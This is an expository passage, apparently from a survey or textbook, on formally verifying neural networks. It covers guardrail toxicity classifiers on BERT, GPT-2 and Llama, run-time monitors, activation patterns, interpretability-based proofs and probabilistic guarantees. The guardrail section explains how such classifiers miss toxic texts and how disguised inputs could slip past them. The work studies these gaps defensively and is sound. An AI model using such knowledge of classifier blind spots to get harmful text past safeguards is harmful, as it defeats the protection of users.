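A guardrail classifier scores how harmful a conversation with a chatbot is, and the system blocks anything that scores above a threshold. Companies usually test such classifiers by red-teaming, in which people or programs try to get harmful text past them. In *Beyond Red-Teaming* (May 2026), Kezins, Ekka and colleagues applied the box construction to three guardrail classifiers they had trained themselves, based on the language models BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B.

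They leave almost the whole network out of the verification. Each model turns a text into one final representation $x$, with 768 coordinates in the standard small versions of BERT and GPT-2 and 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B. The last layer computes the score

$$f(x) = \sigma(w \cdot x + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

where $w$ is a vector of weights and $b$ a constant. The function $\sigma$ always increases, so the lowest score in a box occurs where $w \cdot x + b$ is lowest. Each coordinate contributes separately to this sum. The minimum is therefore at the corner that takes the lowest permitted value $l_i$ wherever $w_i$ is positive and the highest, $h_i$, wherever it is negative:

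$$z_{\min} = b + \sum_i \min(w_i l_i,\, w_i h_i)$$

If the lowest score in the box, $\sigma(z_{\min})$, exceeds the threshold, the classifier flags every representation in the box. For example, take $w = (2, -1)$ and $b = 0.5$, with $x_1$ between 1 and 2 and $x_2$ between 0 and 1. The score is lowest at the corner (1, 1), where $z = 1.5$ and $\sigma(z) = 0.82$, so the specification holds for a threshold of 0.8 but fails for 0.9. This method is exact and needs only one pass through the coordinates, so it is practical even for large models. It also works if the box's axes are rotated, because the same rotation can be applied to the weights.

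Kezins and colleagues built their regions from 10,000 toxic texts. They tried a single box around all the representations and several smaller boxes around clusters of them. They also used two thresholds for the classifier's score. The "optimal" threshold best balances catching toxic texts against not flagging benign ones, on a test set of 100 toxic and 100 benign texts. The "pessimistic" threshold is the lowest score among the toxic test texts, so the classifier catches all of them. For Llama, the two thresholds are the same.

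| | BERT | GPT-2 | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at the optimal threshold | 90% | 80% | 98.5% |
| Optimal threshold | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.80 |
| Pessimistic threshold | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.80 |
| Single box | Counterexample | Counterexample | Counterexample |
| Several boxes | Counterexample | Counterexample | Counterexample |
| Lowest score among the 10,000 toxic texts | 0.070 | 0.002 | 0.003 |

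The results were the same at both thresholds. When there are several boxes, a result of "counterexample" means that at least one box contains a counterexample. Kezins and colleagues conclude that all three classifiers have "safety holes" that ordinary accuracy figures do not show.

### Why the boxes fail

The best and the worst classifier get the same verdict, which suggests that the verdict has more to do with the boxes than with the classifiers. A rough calculation supports this. Suppose that each of the $d$ coordinates varies independently with a standard deviation of 1, and that the weights have total length 1, spread evenly, so that each is $1/\sqrt d$ or $-1/\sqrt d$. Then $w \cdot x$ also has a standard deviation of 1. If the box extends three standard deviations from the centre in every coordinate, the worst corner lowers the sum by

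$$d \times \frac{3}{\sqrt d} = 3\sqrt d$$

For $d = 768$ the corner is 83 standard deviations below the average, and for $d = 4{,}096$ it is 192. In real data with these properties, only about one text in 740 would fall more than 3 standard deviations below the average. To pass, a classifier would have to keep the average toxic text 83 or 192 standard deviations above its threshold, although 4 or 5 would be enough to catch nearly all toxic texts.

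Real weights and coordinates are less even than this calculation assumes. If a single coordinate determined the score, the worst corner would be only 3 standard deviations away, but if 100 coordinates contributed equally, it would be 30 away. A box around 10,000 texts is also wider than the calculation assumes, since the most extreme of 10,000 values from a bell curve is typically almost 4 standard deviations from the centre. The classifiers of Casadio and colleagues have only 30 inputs, and each of their boxes encloses variants of one question instead of a whole class, which is probably why many of those proofs succeed.

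Kezins and colleagues anticipate the objection that their counterexamples come from parts of the latent space where no actual texts lie. They argue that the classifiers miss actual toxic texts too, because when they ran the classifiers on the 10,000 texts, some toxic ones scored far below both thresholds, as the last row of the table shows.

Kezins and colleagues are right that the classifiers miss some toxic texts. But one missed text inside a box guarantees a counterexample, whatever else the box contains, and the single box contains all 10,000 texts by construction. Running the classifiers revealed the low scores without any verification. The reply is also incomplete for the smaller boxes, because the clustering method can leave isolated texts outside every cluster, and Kezins and colleagues don't say whether the missed texts lie inside the boxes that failed.

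A tighter region wouldn't solve the problem. The tightest convex region around the texts' representations is their convex hull, and a linear formula such as $w \cdot x + b$ reaches its minimum over the hull at one of the original points. Verifying the hull therefore means checking the score of each of the 10,000 texts, which is an ordinary test. If every text passed, the guarantee would also cover any new text whose representation fell inside the hull. For Llama, few would, because the hull lies inside the box, and even the box misses most new texts.

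### How many toxic texts a box contains

To measure coverage, Kezins and colleagues built one box per model from 9,900 toxic texts and checked how many of the remaining 100 fell inside it. GPT-2's box contained 83 per cent of them and Llama's only 23 per cent. The researchers infer that Llama, the larger model, spreads its representations of harmful text over a vast region.

The number of coordinates may explain much of the difference. A new text falls outside the box if it sets a record, high or low, in any coordinate. After 9,900 texts, the chance of a new record in one given coordinate is 2 in 9,901. If the coordinates are independent, the chance of no record in any of them is

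$$\left(1 - \tfrac{2}{9901}\right)^{768} \approx 0.86, \qquad \left(1 - \tfrac{2}{9901}\right)^{4096} \approx 0.44$$

The first figure is close to GPT-2's 83 per cent. Llama's 23 per cent is lower than the second figure, probably in part because of the rotation. The rotation fits 4,096 directions to only 9,900 texts, so the box fits those texts more tightly than new ones.

Smaller boxes around clusters raised Llama's coverage to at most 28 per cent and contained more benign texts. GPT-2's single box already contained at least 44 of the 100 benign test texts, so a successful proof for that box would have guaranteed that the classifier blocks those texts.

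### Gaussian mixtures

As an alternative to boxes, Kezins and colleagues fit a *Gaussian mixture* to the representations, which describes them as a weighted combination of bell-shaped clouds. Cloud $c$ has a weight $\pi_c$, a centre $\mu_c$ and a covariance matrix $\Sigma_c$, which describes how its coordinates vary together. For a representation drawn from one cloud, $w \cdot x + b$ follows an ordinary bell curve. The probability that the score exceeds the threshold $\tau$ is therefore

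$$\sum_c \pi_c \left[ 1 - F\!\left( \frac{\ln\frac{\tau}{1-\tau} - (w \cdot \mu_c + b)}{\sqrt{w^{\top} \Sigma_c\, w}} \right) \right]$$

where $F(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most $t$. This avoids the problem of the worst corner, because the corner has practically no probability. It gives the following coverage:

| Threshold | BERT | GPT-2 | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
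| Optimal | 55% | 90% | 80% |
| Pessimistic | 100% | 98% | 80% |

These figures do separate the classifiers, but they describe the fitted mixture, which may not match the texts. At the optimal threshold, BERT caught 86 of the 100 toxic test texts, whereas the mixture predicts 55. Llama's threshold is the lowest score among the 100 toxic test texts, so none of them scored below it. If a fifth of all toxic texts scored below it, as the mixture predicts, the chance that none of these 100 would is $0.8^{100}$, or about 2 in 10 billion. Either the test texts aren't typical of the 10,000 or the mixture fits badly. GPT-2's results are reasonably close to the prediction, with 85 texts caught and 90 per cent predicted.

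A poor fit would not be surprising for Llama, because a full covariance matrix in 4,096 dimensions has about 8.4 million separate entries, too many to estimate reliably from 10,000 texts. Kezins and colleagues therefore use a diagonal matrix, which ignores correlations between coordinates, and they list this as a limitation. BERT's perfect coverage at the pessimistic threshold does not guarantee that every toxic text is covered, since the lowest-scoring one got 0.070, below the threshold of 0.13. Counting how many of the 10,000 texts score above each threshold would estimate coverage directly, without assuming a bell curve.

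### The last layer and the missing text

Kezins and colleagues also acknowledge that the regions cover only the kind of harm in the example texts, in this case toxicity. A request for help with a weapon might produce a representation far from all the regions, and the method would then give no result for it.

The verification also covers only the last layer. As with the tilted stop sign in the previous section, the earlier layers can place an input outside every verified region. Guardrail classifiers are meant to stop attacks such as disguising a toxic message with unusual spelling, but if Llama gives the disguised message the representation of a recipe, even a successful proof doesn't cover it.

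A counterexample is also hard to use. It is a list of 768 or 4,096 numbers, and Kezins and colleagues say that nobody can turn it back into text. Without a decoder, an engineer can't read it, add it to the training data as a text or show that any text produces it. A search might find a text whose representation is close to it, but if the corner is 192 standard deviations from the average, such a text may not exist.

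## Conditions on hidden layers and internal circuits

The guardrail proofs in the previous section cover only vectors inside certain boxes, but a program can check very quickly whether a new vector lies in one. If the program runs this check on every input while the system operates, the proof becomes a guarantee for the whole network on the condition that the input's vector lies in a box, and the program warns whenever it doesn't.

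### Cutting the network in two

Call the early layers of a network $e$ and the remaining layers $t$, so that $f(x) = t(e(x))$, and choose a set $S$ of representations at the cut. *Assume-guarantee reasoning* splits the specification into two statements:

$$\text{assumption: } \; e(x) \in S \qquad\qquad \text{guarantee: } \; \forall v \in S : \; Q(t(v))$$

If the assumption and the guarantee are both true, the output meets the postcondition $Q$. A verifier proves the guarantee once and only has to handle the layers after the cut. A *run-time monitor* checks the assumption for each new input and raises an alarm if the representation falls outside $S$.

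In 2020, Cheng, Huang and colleagues applied this scheme to a network developed by Audi (*Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*). The network computes the car's next waypoint and orientation from a camera image. It is a backup for a conventional system that first detects objects and lane markings. One requirement was that the network should never suggest steering to the far left when the road bends to the right.

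Bound propagation from all possible pixel values would give a set $S$ that is certain to contain every representation, so no monitor would be needed. But $S$ would also include representations of images that no road camera would take, such as pictures without texture, and experts reject the resulting counterexamples. Cheng and colleagues therefore built $S$ from the training images, recording the lowest and highest value of each neuron in a layer close to the output. These images came from one stretch of the A9 motorway in Germany and varied in weather and lane.

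These intervals were often too loose for a proof, so in some cases the researchers also recorded the smallest and largest difference between neighbouring neurons. Suppose two neurons $v_1$ and $v_2$ each range from 0 to 1, and the network steers by $v_2 - v_1$. The intervals alone allow any steering value from −1 to 1. If the two neurons rise and fall together in the training data, so that $v_2 - v_1$ always lies between −0.1 and 0.2, adding these limits narrows the steering range to that interval.

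### A learned test for a bend in the road

The requirement applies only to images of right-hand bends, for which nobody has a formula. Cheng and colleagues trained a second network, the *characteriser* $h$, to recognise these bends from the representation at the cut. The verifier then has to prove

$$\forall v \in S : \; h(v) = \text{yes} \;\Rightarrow\; t(v) \text{ is not far left}$$

The characteriser has the same role as Xie and colleagues' specification network, but it takes a hidden layer as input instead of the image. Cheng and colleagues used it to prove the requirement. They could not prove the stronger property that the network never outputs a straight course at a right-hand bend, and they suspect that the network itself is the cause.

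The proof assumes that the characteriser is always right. To allow for mistakes, Cheng and colleagues let $\gamma$ be the probability that an image shows a bend and the characteriser misses it. They claim that the guarantee holds with probability $1 - \gamma$, provided the network behaves safely on any training images the characteriser misses.

This figure can mislead when the scene is rare. If 1 per cent of images show a right-hand bend, a characteriser that never detects one has $\gamma = 0.01$. The guarantee then holds with 99 per cent probability, even though the proof covers no bends. The share of bends that the characteriser misses, which is 100 per cent in this example, would be more informative.

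The characteriser and the steering output also depend on the same early layers, so the proof may not cover an image that those layers represent wrongly, as with the tilted stop sign. If a snow-covered right-hand bend gets the representation of a left-hand one, the monitor won't flag it, because that representation is ordinary.

### What an alarm means

An alarm means that the proof does not apply to the current image, though the steering suggestion may still be correct. Cheng and colleagues treat an alarm as a hint that the training data is incomplete or that the car has left the conditions its developers designed the system for.

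They don't report how often their monitor raised an alarm. As with the boxes around toxic texts, an ordinary new input falls outside $S$ if it sets a record in any coordinate. With 10,000 training images and 100 independent neurons, the chance of this is

$$1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{2}{10{,}001}\right)^{100} \approx 2\%$$

At 30 images per second, the monitor would raise a false alarm about every two seconds. Correlations between neurons would lower this rate, and the limits on differences would increase it. Engineers can widen the intervals to get fewer alarms, but this makes the guarantee harder to prove.

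### Patterns of active neurons

*Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (Geng, Le et al., 2022) defines the precondition by which neurons are active and ignores their exact values. A *neural activation pattern* requires some neurons to be active and others inactive, and leaves the rest free. One pattern covers many linear regions, and the verifier doesn't need to split on the neurons that the pattern fixes. VNN-LIB 2.0 now lets engineers name such hidden neurons in a specification.

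They learned one pattern for each handwritten digit, using a network with four layers of 256 neurons. For each digit, they counted how often each neuron was active on the training images. A neuron went into the pattern if it was in the same state for at least a chosen share of those images. The table shows how many of the 10,000 test images follow the patterns:

| Required agreement | Follow their own digit's pattern | Test images of the digit 1 only | Follow another digit's pattern |
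|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 9,749 | 1,124 of 1,135 | 208 |
| 99% | 7,815 | 959 of 1,135 | 24 |
| 95% | 2,924 | 456 of 1,135 | 1 |
| 90% | 778 | 126 of 1,135 | 0 |

Lowering the required agreement adds neurons to the pattern, so fewer images follow it. At 99 per cent, the verifier Marabou proved that every input in the whole input space that follows the pattern for the digit 1 receives the label 1. The pattern covers 84 per cent of the test images of that digit. The main results include no such proof for any other digit. The patterns at 100 per cent agreement were too general. Even within a pixel ball of radius 0.2 around one image of a 1, Marabou could rule out only two of the nine wrong labels.

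Pixel balls contain far fewer unseen images. Geng, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* that balls of radius 0.2 contained no test images.

Their paper also removes unnecessary neurons from the patterns. The basic algorithm drops one neuron at a time from the pattern and uses Marabou to check whether the proof still succeeds. If the proof fails or takes more than five minutes, the neuron is put back. For the digit 0, this reduced the pattern from 751 neurons to 480 and raised its coverage of the test images from 72 to 99 per cent. For the digit 1, coverage rose from 70 to 99 per cent, although the earlier paper gave the starting figure as 84 per cent. A version that tests random groups of neurons needed about 30 calls to Marabou per digit instead of more than 700, and reached about 93 per cent coverage.

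Geng and colleagues also estimate that the region for the digit 0 grew by a factor of $10^8$. In 784 dimensions, a box grows by that factor if each side becomes only 2.4 per cent longer, so coverage of test images is the better measure.

High coverage doesn't show that the network's answers are right. Like other preconditions inferred from a trained network, a pattern describes what the network does, so it may include a badly written 7 that the network classifies as a 1. Geng and colleagues nevertheless describe theirs as a candidate for a "machine-checkable definition" of the digit. If Marabou proved all ten patterns at 99 per cent agreement, the proofs would also guarantee that the network's answers differ from the labels of the 24 images in the last column. Some of those labels may be wrong, since people would read some digits in the dataset differently.

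Less can be proved with patterns on larger networks. On a network for small colour photographs with 2,568 ReLUs, the earlier paper combined patterns with pixel balls of radius 0.12, ten times the usual radius. Marabou then ruled out one chosen wrong label for three of seven images. Geng and colleagues could prove nothing for VGG-19, an image classifier with 8,192 neurons in the layers they examined. However, the patterns rejected every adversarial example they generated, 100 for each image tested. Those attacks apparently aimed only to change the label, so an attacker who also tried to stay within the pattern might succeed.

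### Proofs about the computation itself

*Mechanistic interpretability* is the attempt to work out from a network's weights and representations what algorithm it has learned. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, use such findings to prove how accurate a network is. Andric (2025), in *BlockCert*, extracts pieces of language models and attaches a certificate to each. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, look for a small part of a network that provably behaves like the whole. (This Katz is Guy Katz, of Reluplex.)

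| Work | What the certificate states | Largest model | Inputs covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gross and colleagues | A lower limit on accuracy | One attention layer, about 8,300 parameters | All 16.8 million possible inputs |
| Andric | The measured error of extracted blocks | All 22 blocks of a model with 1.1 billion parameters, and three blocks of one with about 3 billion | At most ten prompts |
| Hadad and colleagues | A limit on how far a part's output differs from the whole network's | 72 filters | Every image in small balls around a few test images |

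Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers to return the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. A transformer combines information from its inputs by giving each one a weight, called attention. In these networks, a number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as a number that is one smaller, and the network copies what it attends to. The 10 receives about 98 per cent of the attention when the input is 10, 7, 3, 1, but only 53 per cent when it is 10, 9, 9, 9.

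Running the network on every input proves its exact accuracy. A shorter proof, meaning one with fewer arithmetic operations, replaces most of these runs with an argument about the weights, but the accuracy it guarantees is lower than the exact one.

| Proof | Operations | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | $2^{47}$ | 99.92% |
| Check only inputs with at most three different numbers | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% |
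| Also bound parts of the network separately | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% |
| The same, without a correction for shared variables | $2^{21}$ | 34.9% |

The second proof relies on a theorem that the network handles an input correctly if it handles a set of simpler inputs correctly, each containing only the largest number, the last number and at most one other. The proof is about four million times shorter than running the network on every input, and the gain grows quickly with input length, since there are about $10^{18}$ possible inputs of ten numbers. But it only shows that the network fails on at most about 790,000 inputs, while the actual number is about 13,000.

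The third proof loses accuracy because, like interval bounds, it minimizes each part of the network's output separately. Suppose one part of the network contributes $y$ and another contributes $-y + z$, where $y$ lies between 0 and 10 and $z$ is close to zero. The separate minimums are 0 and about −10, so the bound on the sum is about −10, although the $y$ terms always cancel and the sum is just $z$. The correction moves the part of the second term that depends on $y$ into the first before taking minimums. This doubles the accuracy that Gross and colleagues can prove.

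Small approximation errors are a more serious obstacle. The network computes attention by multiplying several matrices, and the largest component of the product is about 620 times the size of the next. Gross and colleagues can keep that component and bound the remainder. But when they approximate each matrix separately, they have to assume that the errors combine in the worst possible way, which makes the resulting accuracy bound useless. They call this *structureless noise*. They suspect that often no short explanation exists for why such errors stay small in practice, which would make the problem worse in networks with more layers.

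The method can also test interpretations. When the attention matrix was closer to a single component, proofs of the same length gave better bounds. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends using compact proofs to grade the accuracy and simplicity of an interpretation found by other means. The AXRP interview *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability* (2025) presents these proofs as a check on whether interpretability is working.

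 *Evaluating Explanations* adds that an interpretation generally has to describe the network's actual mechanism for the bound to be worth anything.

### Certificates for extracted blocks

Andric's BlockCert works with real language models, but its certificates only report measurements. A transformer is a stack of blocks, and BlockCert rewrites each block in an explicit format and runs the copy on a few recorded prompts. The certificate lists the errors and includes a digital fingerprint of the files, so anyone can repeat the calculation. To pass, a block must, among other things, have an error of 0.01 or less on at least 94 per cent of the tokens.

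The copies use the original weights, so errors come only from numerical differences between the two implementations. When Andric replaced every block of TinyLlama, the 1.1-billion-parameter model, with its copy, the average quality of the model's predictions on ten prompts barely changed. The program therefore reproduces the blocks faithfully on those prompts, but, as Andric acknowledges, it doesn't explain what they do.

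Andric also proves in Lean how errors in separate blocks can add up. If block $i$ has an error of at most $\varepsilon_i$ on every input, and block $j$ magnifies differences by at most $L_j$, the final error is at most

$$\sum_i \varepsilon_i \prod_{j > i} L_j$$

The theorem is correct, but it gives no useful bound for TinyLlama. The estimates of $L_j$ for five of its 22 blocks range from about 160,000 to 600,000. If $L_j$ were only 100,000 for every block, an error of 0.002 in the first block would add $2 \times 10^{102}$ to the bound, whereas the largest error Andric observed was about 2. The errors $\varepsilon_i$ also come from the recorded prompts, while the theorem requires bounds that hold for all inputs.

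### Certified circuits

A *circuit* is a subset of a network's components that researchers believe is responsible for some behaviour. To test a circuit, they fix all other components at constant values, often zero, and compare its outputs with those of the full network. Hadad and colleagues require the two to agree within a tolerance $\delta$ on every image in a union of balls $Z$:

$$\forall z \in Z : \; \|f_{\text{circuit}}(z) - f(z)\| \le \delta$$

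One verification method joins the circuit and the full network into one larger network with a shared input, which α,β-CROWN can verify. The algorithm removes one component at a time and restores it if the proof fails. The usual method decides which components to keep by running the network on sample images.

| Task | Components | Circuit from samples | Samples: circuits that hold on the whole region | Certified circuit | Time to certify |
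|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering on a taxiway | 8 | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |
| Digits | 31 | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 48 | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Small photographs | 72 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |

The certified circuits are only slightly larger than the ones found by sampling, so sampling leaves out a few components that matter for nearby images. Each circuit in the table covers balls around just three test images. The certificate doesn't show that the full network classifies those images correctly.

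Fixing the other components at zero can also put the network in a state that never occurs in use. Hadad and colleagues therefore certify a second property, that the circuit still agrees with the full network for every value the other components could take on inputs from a chosen region. Between 38 and 58 per cent of the circuits found by fixing the other components at zero passed this test.

### Whether hidden units keep their meaning

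A characteriser or a pattern describes a scene only if hidden values mean the same thing on new inputs as they did on the examples. The main reason to doubt this is that a single neuron often responds to several unrelated features. Networks can also store more features than they have neurons by giving each feature its own direction, which is called *superposition*.

For example, two neurons can represent three features:

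$$\text{pedestrian} = (1, 0), \qquad \text{bicycle} = \left(-\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right), \qquad \text{tree} = \left(-\tfrac12, -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right)$$

Suppose a layer has two neurons, the first of which indicates a pedestrian, and it represents an image as the sum of the directions for the objects shown. A pedestrian alone gives the first neuron a value of 1. Adding a bicycle lowers the value to ½, and adding a tree as well brings both neurons to zero because the three directions cancel. A precondition that requires the first neuron to be at least 0.8 covers a pedestrian alone but excludes a person pushing a bicycle. The proof can succeed without revealing that this case was excluded.

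Information may also be missing from the layer. When Cheng and colleagues trained a characteriser to detect traffic in adjacent lanes, it did little better than chance. They suggest that layers close to the output discard whatever the network doesn't need for its answer. Ordinary testing reveals this failure, but if a characteriser works on the A9 and fails on country roads, testing it on images from the A9 won't reveal the problem.

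One answer to the objection is that a combination of neurons can be specific even if each neuron is not. The digit patterns support this, since very few test images follow another digit's pattern at 99 per cent agreement. But the test images come from the same dataset, so this result shows little about unfamiliar images.

Another answer is that some proofs don't depend on interpreting the network correctly. If Gross and colleagues misinterpret a network, they get a lower accuracy bound, but the bound is still true. They can prove it because "the largest of four numbers" has an exact definition. "Pedestrian" doesn't, so someone still has to establish how the hidden values relate to actual pedestrians on the street.

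Researchers can also look for directions that each correspond to one feature, and Andric suggests using BlockCert's extracted blocks to find them. A proof based on such features would have to bound everything they leave out, which brings back the problem of structureless noise.

There is some evidence that mechanisms can be stable across networks. Gross and colleagues worked out the attention mechanism in one transformer and then confirmed it in all 151 transformers in the study, each trained from different random initial weights. But they all had the same architecture and a very simple task.

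Even within one network, a certificate may not identify a unique mechanism. Hadad and colleagues give an example with two inputs, each 0 or 1, in which the full network returns $x_2$. One component computes $x_2$ directly. A second computes $x_1$, a third computes whether exactly one of $x_1$ and $x_2$ is 1, and combining their outputs also gives $x_2$. These two circuits share no components, yet each matches the full network on every input, so proving that a circuit matches the network doesn't establish which of them explains how the network works.

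## Probabilistic guarantees and learned latent dynamics

Many generative models draw their latent codes from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve), which has no largest or smallest value. A claim about every code must therefore hold even for a code of a million, where a decoder that produces good images near zero may produce garbage. Dvijotham, Garnelo and colleagues (2018), in *Verification of deep probabilistic models*, argue that worst-case claims about such models are likely to be meaningless or trivial. They instead require a property to hold with high probability over randomly drawn codes.

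Restricting the latent codes to a box, as Katz and colleagues did for the taxiing aircraft, restores a worst-case claim, but only for codes inside the box. If each latent number is drawn independently from a standard normal distribution, a single number falls between −3 and 3 in 99.7 per cent of draws. All the numbers fall in that range in 97.9 per cent of draws when there are eight, and in only 76 per cent when there are 100.

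### High probability for every input

Dvijotham and colleagues consider a network $f(x, z)$ with two inputs. The user supplies $x$, the conditioning input, and the model draws the latent vector $z$ at random. Their specification is

$$\forall x \in \mathcal{X} : \; \mathbb{P}_z\big(c^{\top} f(x, z) + d \ge 0\big) \le \epsilon$$

where $c$ and $d$ describe a linear limit on the output. "For all" still applies to $x$, and the probability concerns only $z$.

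Suppose $f(x, z) = x + 0.1z$ must stay below 1, where $x$ is between 0 and 0.5 and $z$ is a standard Gaussian latent variable. The worst-case specification is false, since $x = 0.5$ and $z = 6$ give 1.1. But even at $x = 0.5$, the output reaches 1 only if $z$ is at least 5, which happens about three times in ten million draws. The probability of a violation is therefore far below $\epsilon = 0.01$, so the probabilistic specification holds.

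For a real network, finding the worst $x$ is hard, and so is computing the probability for even a single $x$. Dvijotham and colleagues first confine $z$ to a box and propagate bounds through the layers. They use these bounds to find a linear function of $z$ that is never below the quantity of interest:

$$c^{\top} f(x, z) + d \;\le\; g + \nu^{\top} z \qquad \text{for every } x \in \mathcal{X} \text{ and every } z \text{ in the box}$$

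A weighted sum of independent Gaussian numbers follows a bell curve too, so the probability that the right-hand side reaches zero has an exact formula. Adding the probability that $z$ falls outside the box gives

$$\mathbb{P}_z\big(c^{\top} f(x, z) + d \ge 0\big) \;\le\; F\!\left(\frac{g}{\|\nu\|}\right) + \mathbb{P}(z \notin \text{box})$$

where $F(t)$ is again the probability that a standard normal variable is at most $t$. A larger box makes the second term smaller but usually loosens the linear function. Gradient descent looks for the best compromise. In the small example, $g = -0.5$ and $\nu = 0.1$, so the first term is $F(-5)$, and the exact formula needs no box.

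The proof establishes a stronger guarantee than the specification requires. The specification only limits how often each $x$ fails, so it could hold even if every draw of $z$ failed at some $x$. But the linear function doesn't depend on $x$, so a draw that keeps it below zero is safe for all $x$.

In their experiment, a network whose decoder has three hidden layers of 64 neurons predicts an unknown curve from a few known points. The curves are cumulative distribution functions, which never decrease. For each interval of width 0.02 on the horizontal axis, the method finds upper and lower bounds that contain the prediction with 99 per cent probability. Both bounds rise from left to right, as they should. This is weaker than proving that the predicted curves never decrease, because a curve can dip while staying between rising bounds.

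The 99 per cent applies to random draws from the model. Like the Gaussian-mixture figures for guardrail classifiers, it does not measure how often real data would meet the condition.

### Trials without a failure

A tester can also take the probability over real inputs, and doesn't need the network's weights to do so. Suppose the tester draws $N$ inputs independently from the distribution that the network will meet in use, checks each answer and finds no failure. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of this result is $(1-p)^N$. For a rate of 0.1 per cent and 3,000 trials,

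$$0.999^{3000} \approx 0.0497$$

After 3,000 trials without a failure, the tester can state with 95 per cent confidence that the network's failure rate is at most about 0.1 per cent. A network that fails more often than that would pass all 3,000 trials less than 5 per cent of the time.

Only the choice of test inputs is random; the network and its failure rate are fixed. The 95 per cent confidence level therefore describes the testing procedure, which produces a false bound at most 5 per cent of the time. It does not mean that the network has a 95 per cent chance of being safe, or that 95 per cent of inputs are safe.

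The number of input dimensions doesn't appear in the formula, so 3,000 trials give the same bound for the five inputs of ACAS Xu and the 150,528 inputs of VGGNet-16. Sampling also avoids both difficulties with writing specifications, because nobody has to define real images or pedestrians with a formula. A camera can supply the images, and a person can judge the network's 3,000 answers.

Showing that a network's failure rate is at most $p$ takes about $3/p$ trials, so a bound of one failure in a billion inputs would take about three billion trials. A failure rate of 0.1 per cent is too high for many uses. At that rate, a network processing 30 camera images per second would give about 108 wrong answers an hour.

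The trials also have to be fresh, meaning that they were not used to choose or correct the network. Suppose a company separately tests 20 networks, each with a failure rate of 0.1 per cent, and releases one that passes. Each network has a 0.9503 chance of failing the test, so the chance that at least one passes is $1 - 0.9503^{20}$, or 64 per cent, and the pass is weak evidence of reliability. Fixing the mistakes found in a test set and then reusing the set creates a similar problem.

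### Inputs chosen by an adversary

An attacker doesn't draw inputs at random, so a small failure rate offers little protection. Suppose a classifier of 784-pixel digits scores the correct label for a picture $100\epsilon$ higher than the next label. Brightening any pixel by some amount reduces this lead by the same amount, and darkening it increases the lead.

If every pixel changes by a random amount between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$, most of the changes cancel. Their sum has a standard deviation of about $16\epsilon$, so the chance that they eliminate the lead is below one in a billion. Three thousand random trials would almost certainly find no such case. An attacker who brightens every pixel by $\epsilon$ reduces the lead by $784\epsilon$, nearly eight times the amount needed to eliminate it.

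The ratio of the worst change to the standard deviation of a random change grows with the square root of the dimension, as with the worst corner of the boxes around toxic texts. It is about 4 for five inputs and 48 for 784. The statistical bound remains true, but it does not establish local robustness, which depends on the worst change.

### Conformal prediction

Many systems make errors of varying size instead of simply passing or failing. *Conformal prediction* uses past errors to set a limit that the next error will probably not exceed. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Zhao and Yu, 2024) surveys its use in designing controllers, verifying them before operation and monitoring them during it.

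Suppose an engineer has measured 99 errors, the calibration data, and wants an upper limit for the next error. The method assumes that the 100 errors are *exchangeable*, meaning that every order is equally likely, as with independent draws from one distribution. The new error is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places when the errors are sorted by size. It exceeds the 95th smallest calibration error only if it takes one of the last five places, which happens at most 5 per cent of the time.

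In general, with $K$ calibration errors and a permitted failure probability $\delta$, the limit is the calibration error with rank

$$r = \lceil (K+1)(1-\delta) \rceil$$

If $r$ is greater than $K$, there is too little data and the limit is infinite. A 95 per cent guarantee needs at least 19 calibration errors.

The 95 per cent in this guarantee is an average over both the new error and all the calibration sets that the engineer might have collected. With 99 errors, the true coverage of the limit from one particular set varies by about two percentage points either way. The 3,000 trials without a failure, by contrast, gave two numbers, a failure rate and a confidence in it.

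The guarantee is also an average over situations, so it can hold even if the limit fails in every image of a rare kind, such as foggy scenes. The figure for the characteriser that missed every right-hand bend had the same weakness.

Exchangeability is the assumption most likely to fail. If the calibration images come from sunny days and the car drives at night, the new error may always be larger than every calibration error. Successive video frames resemble each other, so a thousand frames from one drive provide much less evidence than a thousand separate drives. A new controller also takes the car to new places, which changes the images its camera records.

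Engineers can check the assumption if they have data from the new environment. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) builds an abstract model of perception from recorded runs and uses it to prove a probabilistic safety guarantee. It then starts from a prior belief about how perception behaves in the new environment and tests the guarantee against runs recorded there.

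### Instability that a finite test misses

*The Boundaries of Verifiable Accuracy, Robustness, and Generalisation in Deep Learning* (Bastounis, Gorban and colleagues, 2023) proves that accuracy on training and test data can be very weak evidence of stability. The theorem concerns two-class classifiers with $n \ge 2$ inputs, at least one hidden layer, and at least $2n$ neurons in the first hidden layer. The hidden activation function is constant below some threshold and increasing above it, like a ReLU, and the last layer outputs 0 or 1 depending on the sign of its input. Examples from different classes are at least a fixed distance apart.

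Under these conditions, there is an infinite family of data distributions with the following property. Some network classifies all $M$ training and test examples correctly, yet it is unstable on nearly half of them. For any $q$ between 0 and ½, the number of unstable examples is at least $(\tfrac12 - q)M$, rounded down, with probability at least

$$1 - e^{-2q^2 M}$$

With 10,000 examples and $q = 0.02$, this means the probability of at least 4,800 unstable examples is above 99.9 per cent. A tiny random change to an unstable example flips the answer with probability at least $1 - 2^{-n}$.

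This figure follows from the construction, in which the network outputs 1 inside a cube and the unstable examples sit exactly on its corners. A small change keeps a corner point inside the cube only if all $n$ coordinates move inwards or stay the same. This happens a quarter of the time with two inputs and about once in a million times with 20.

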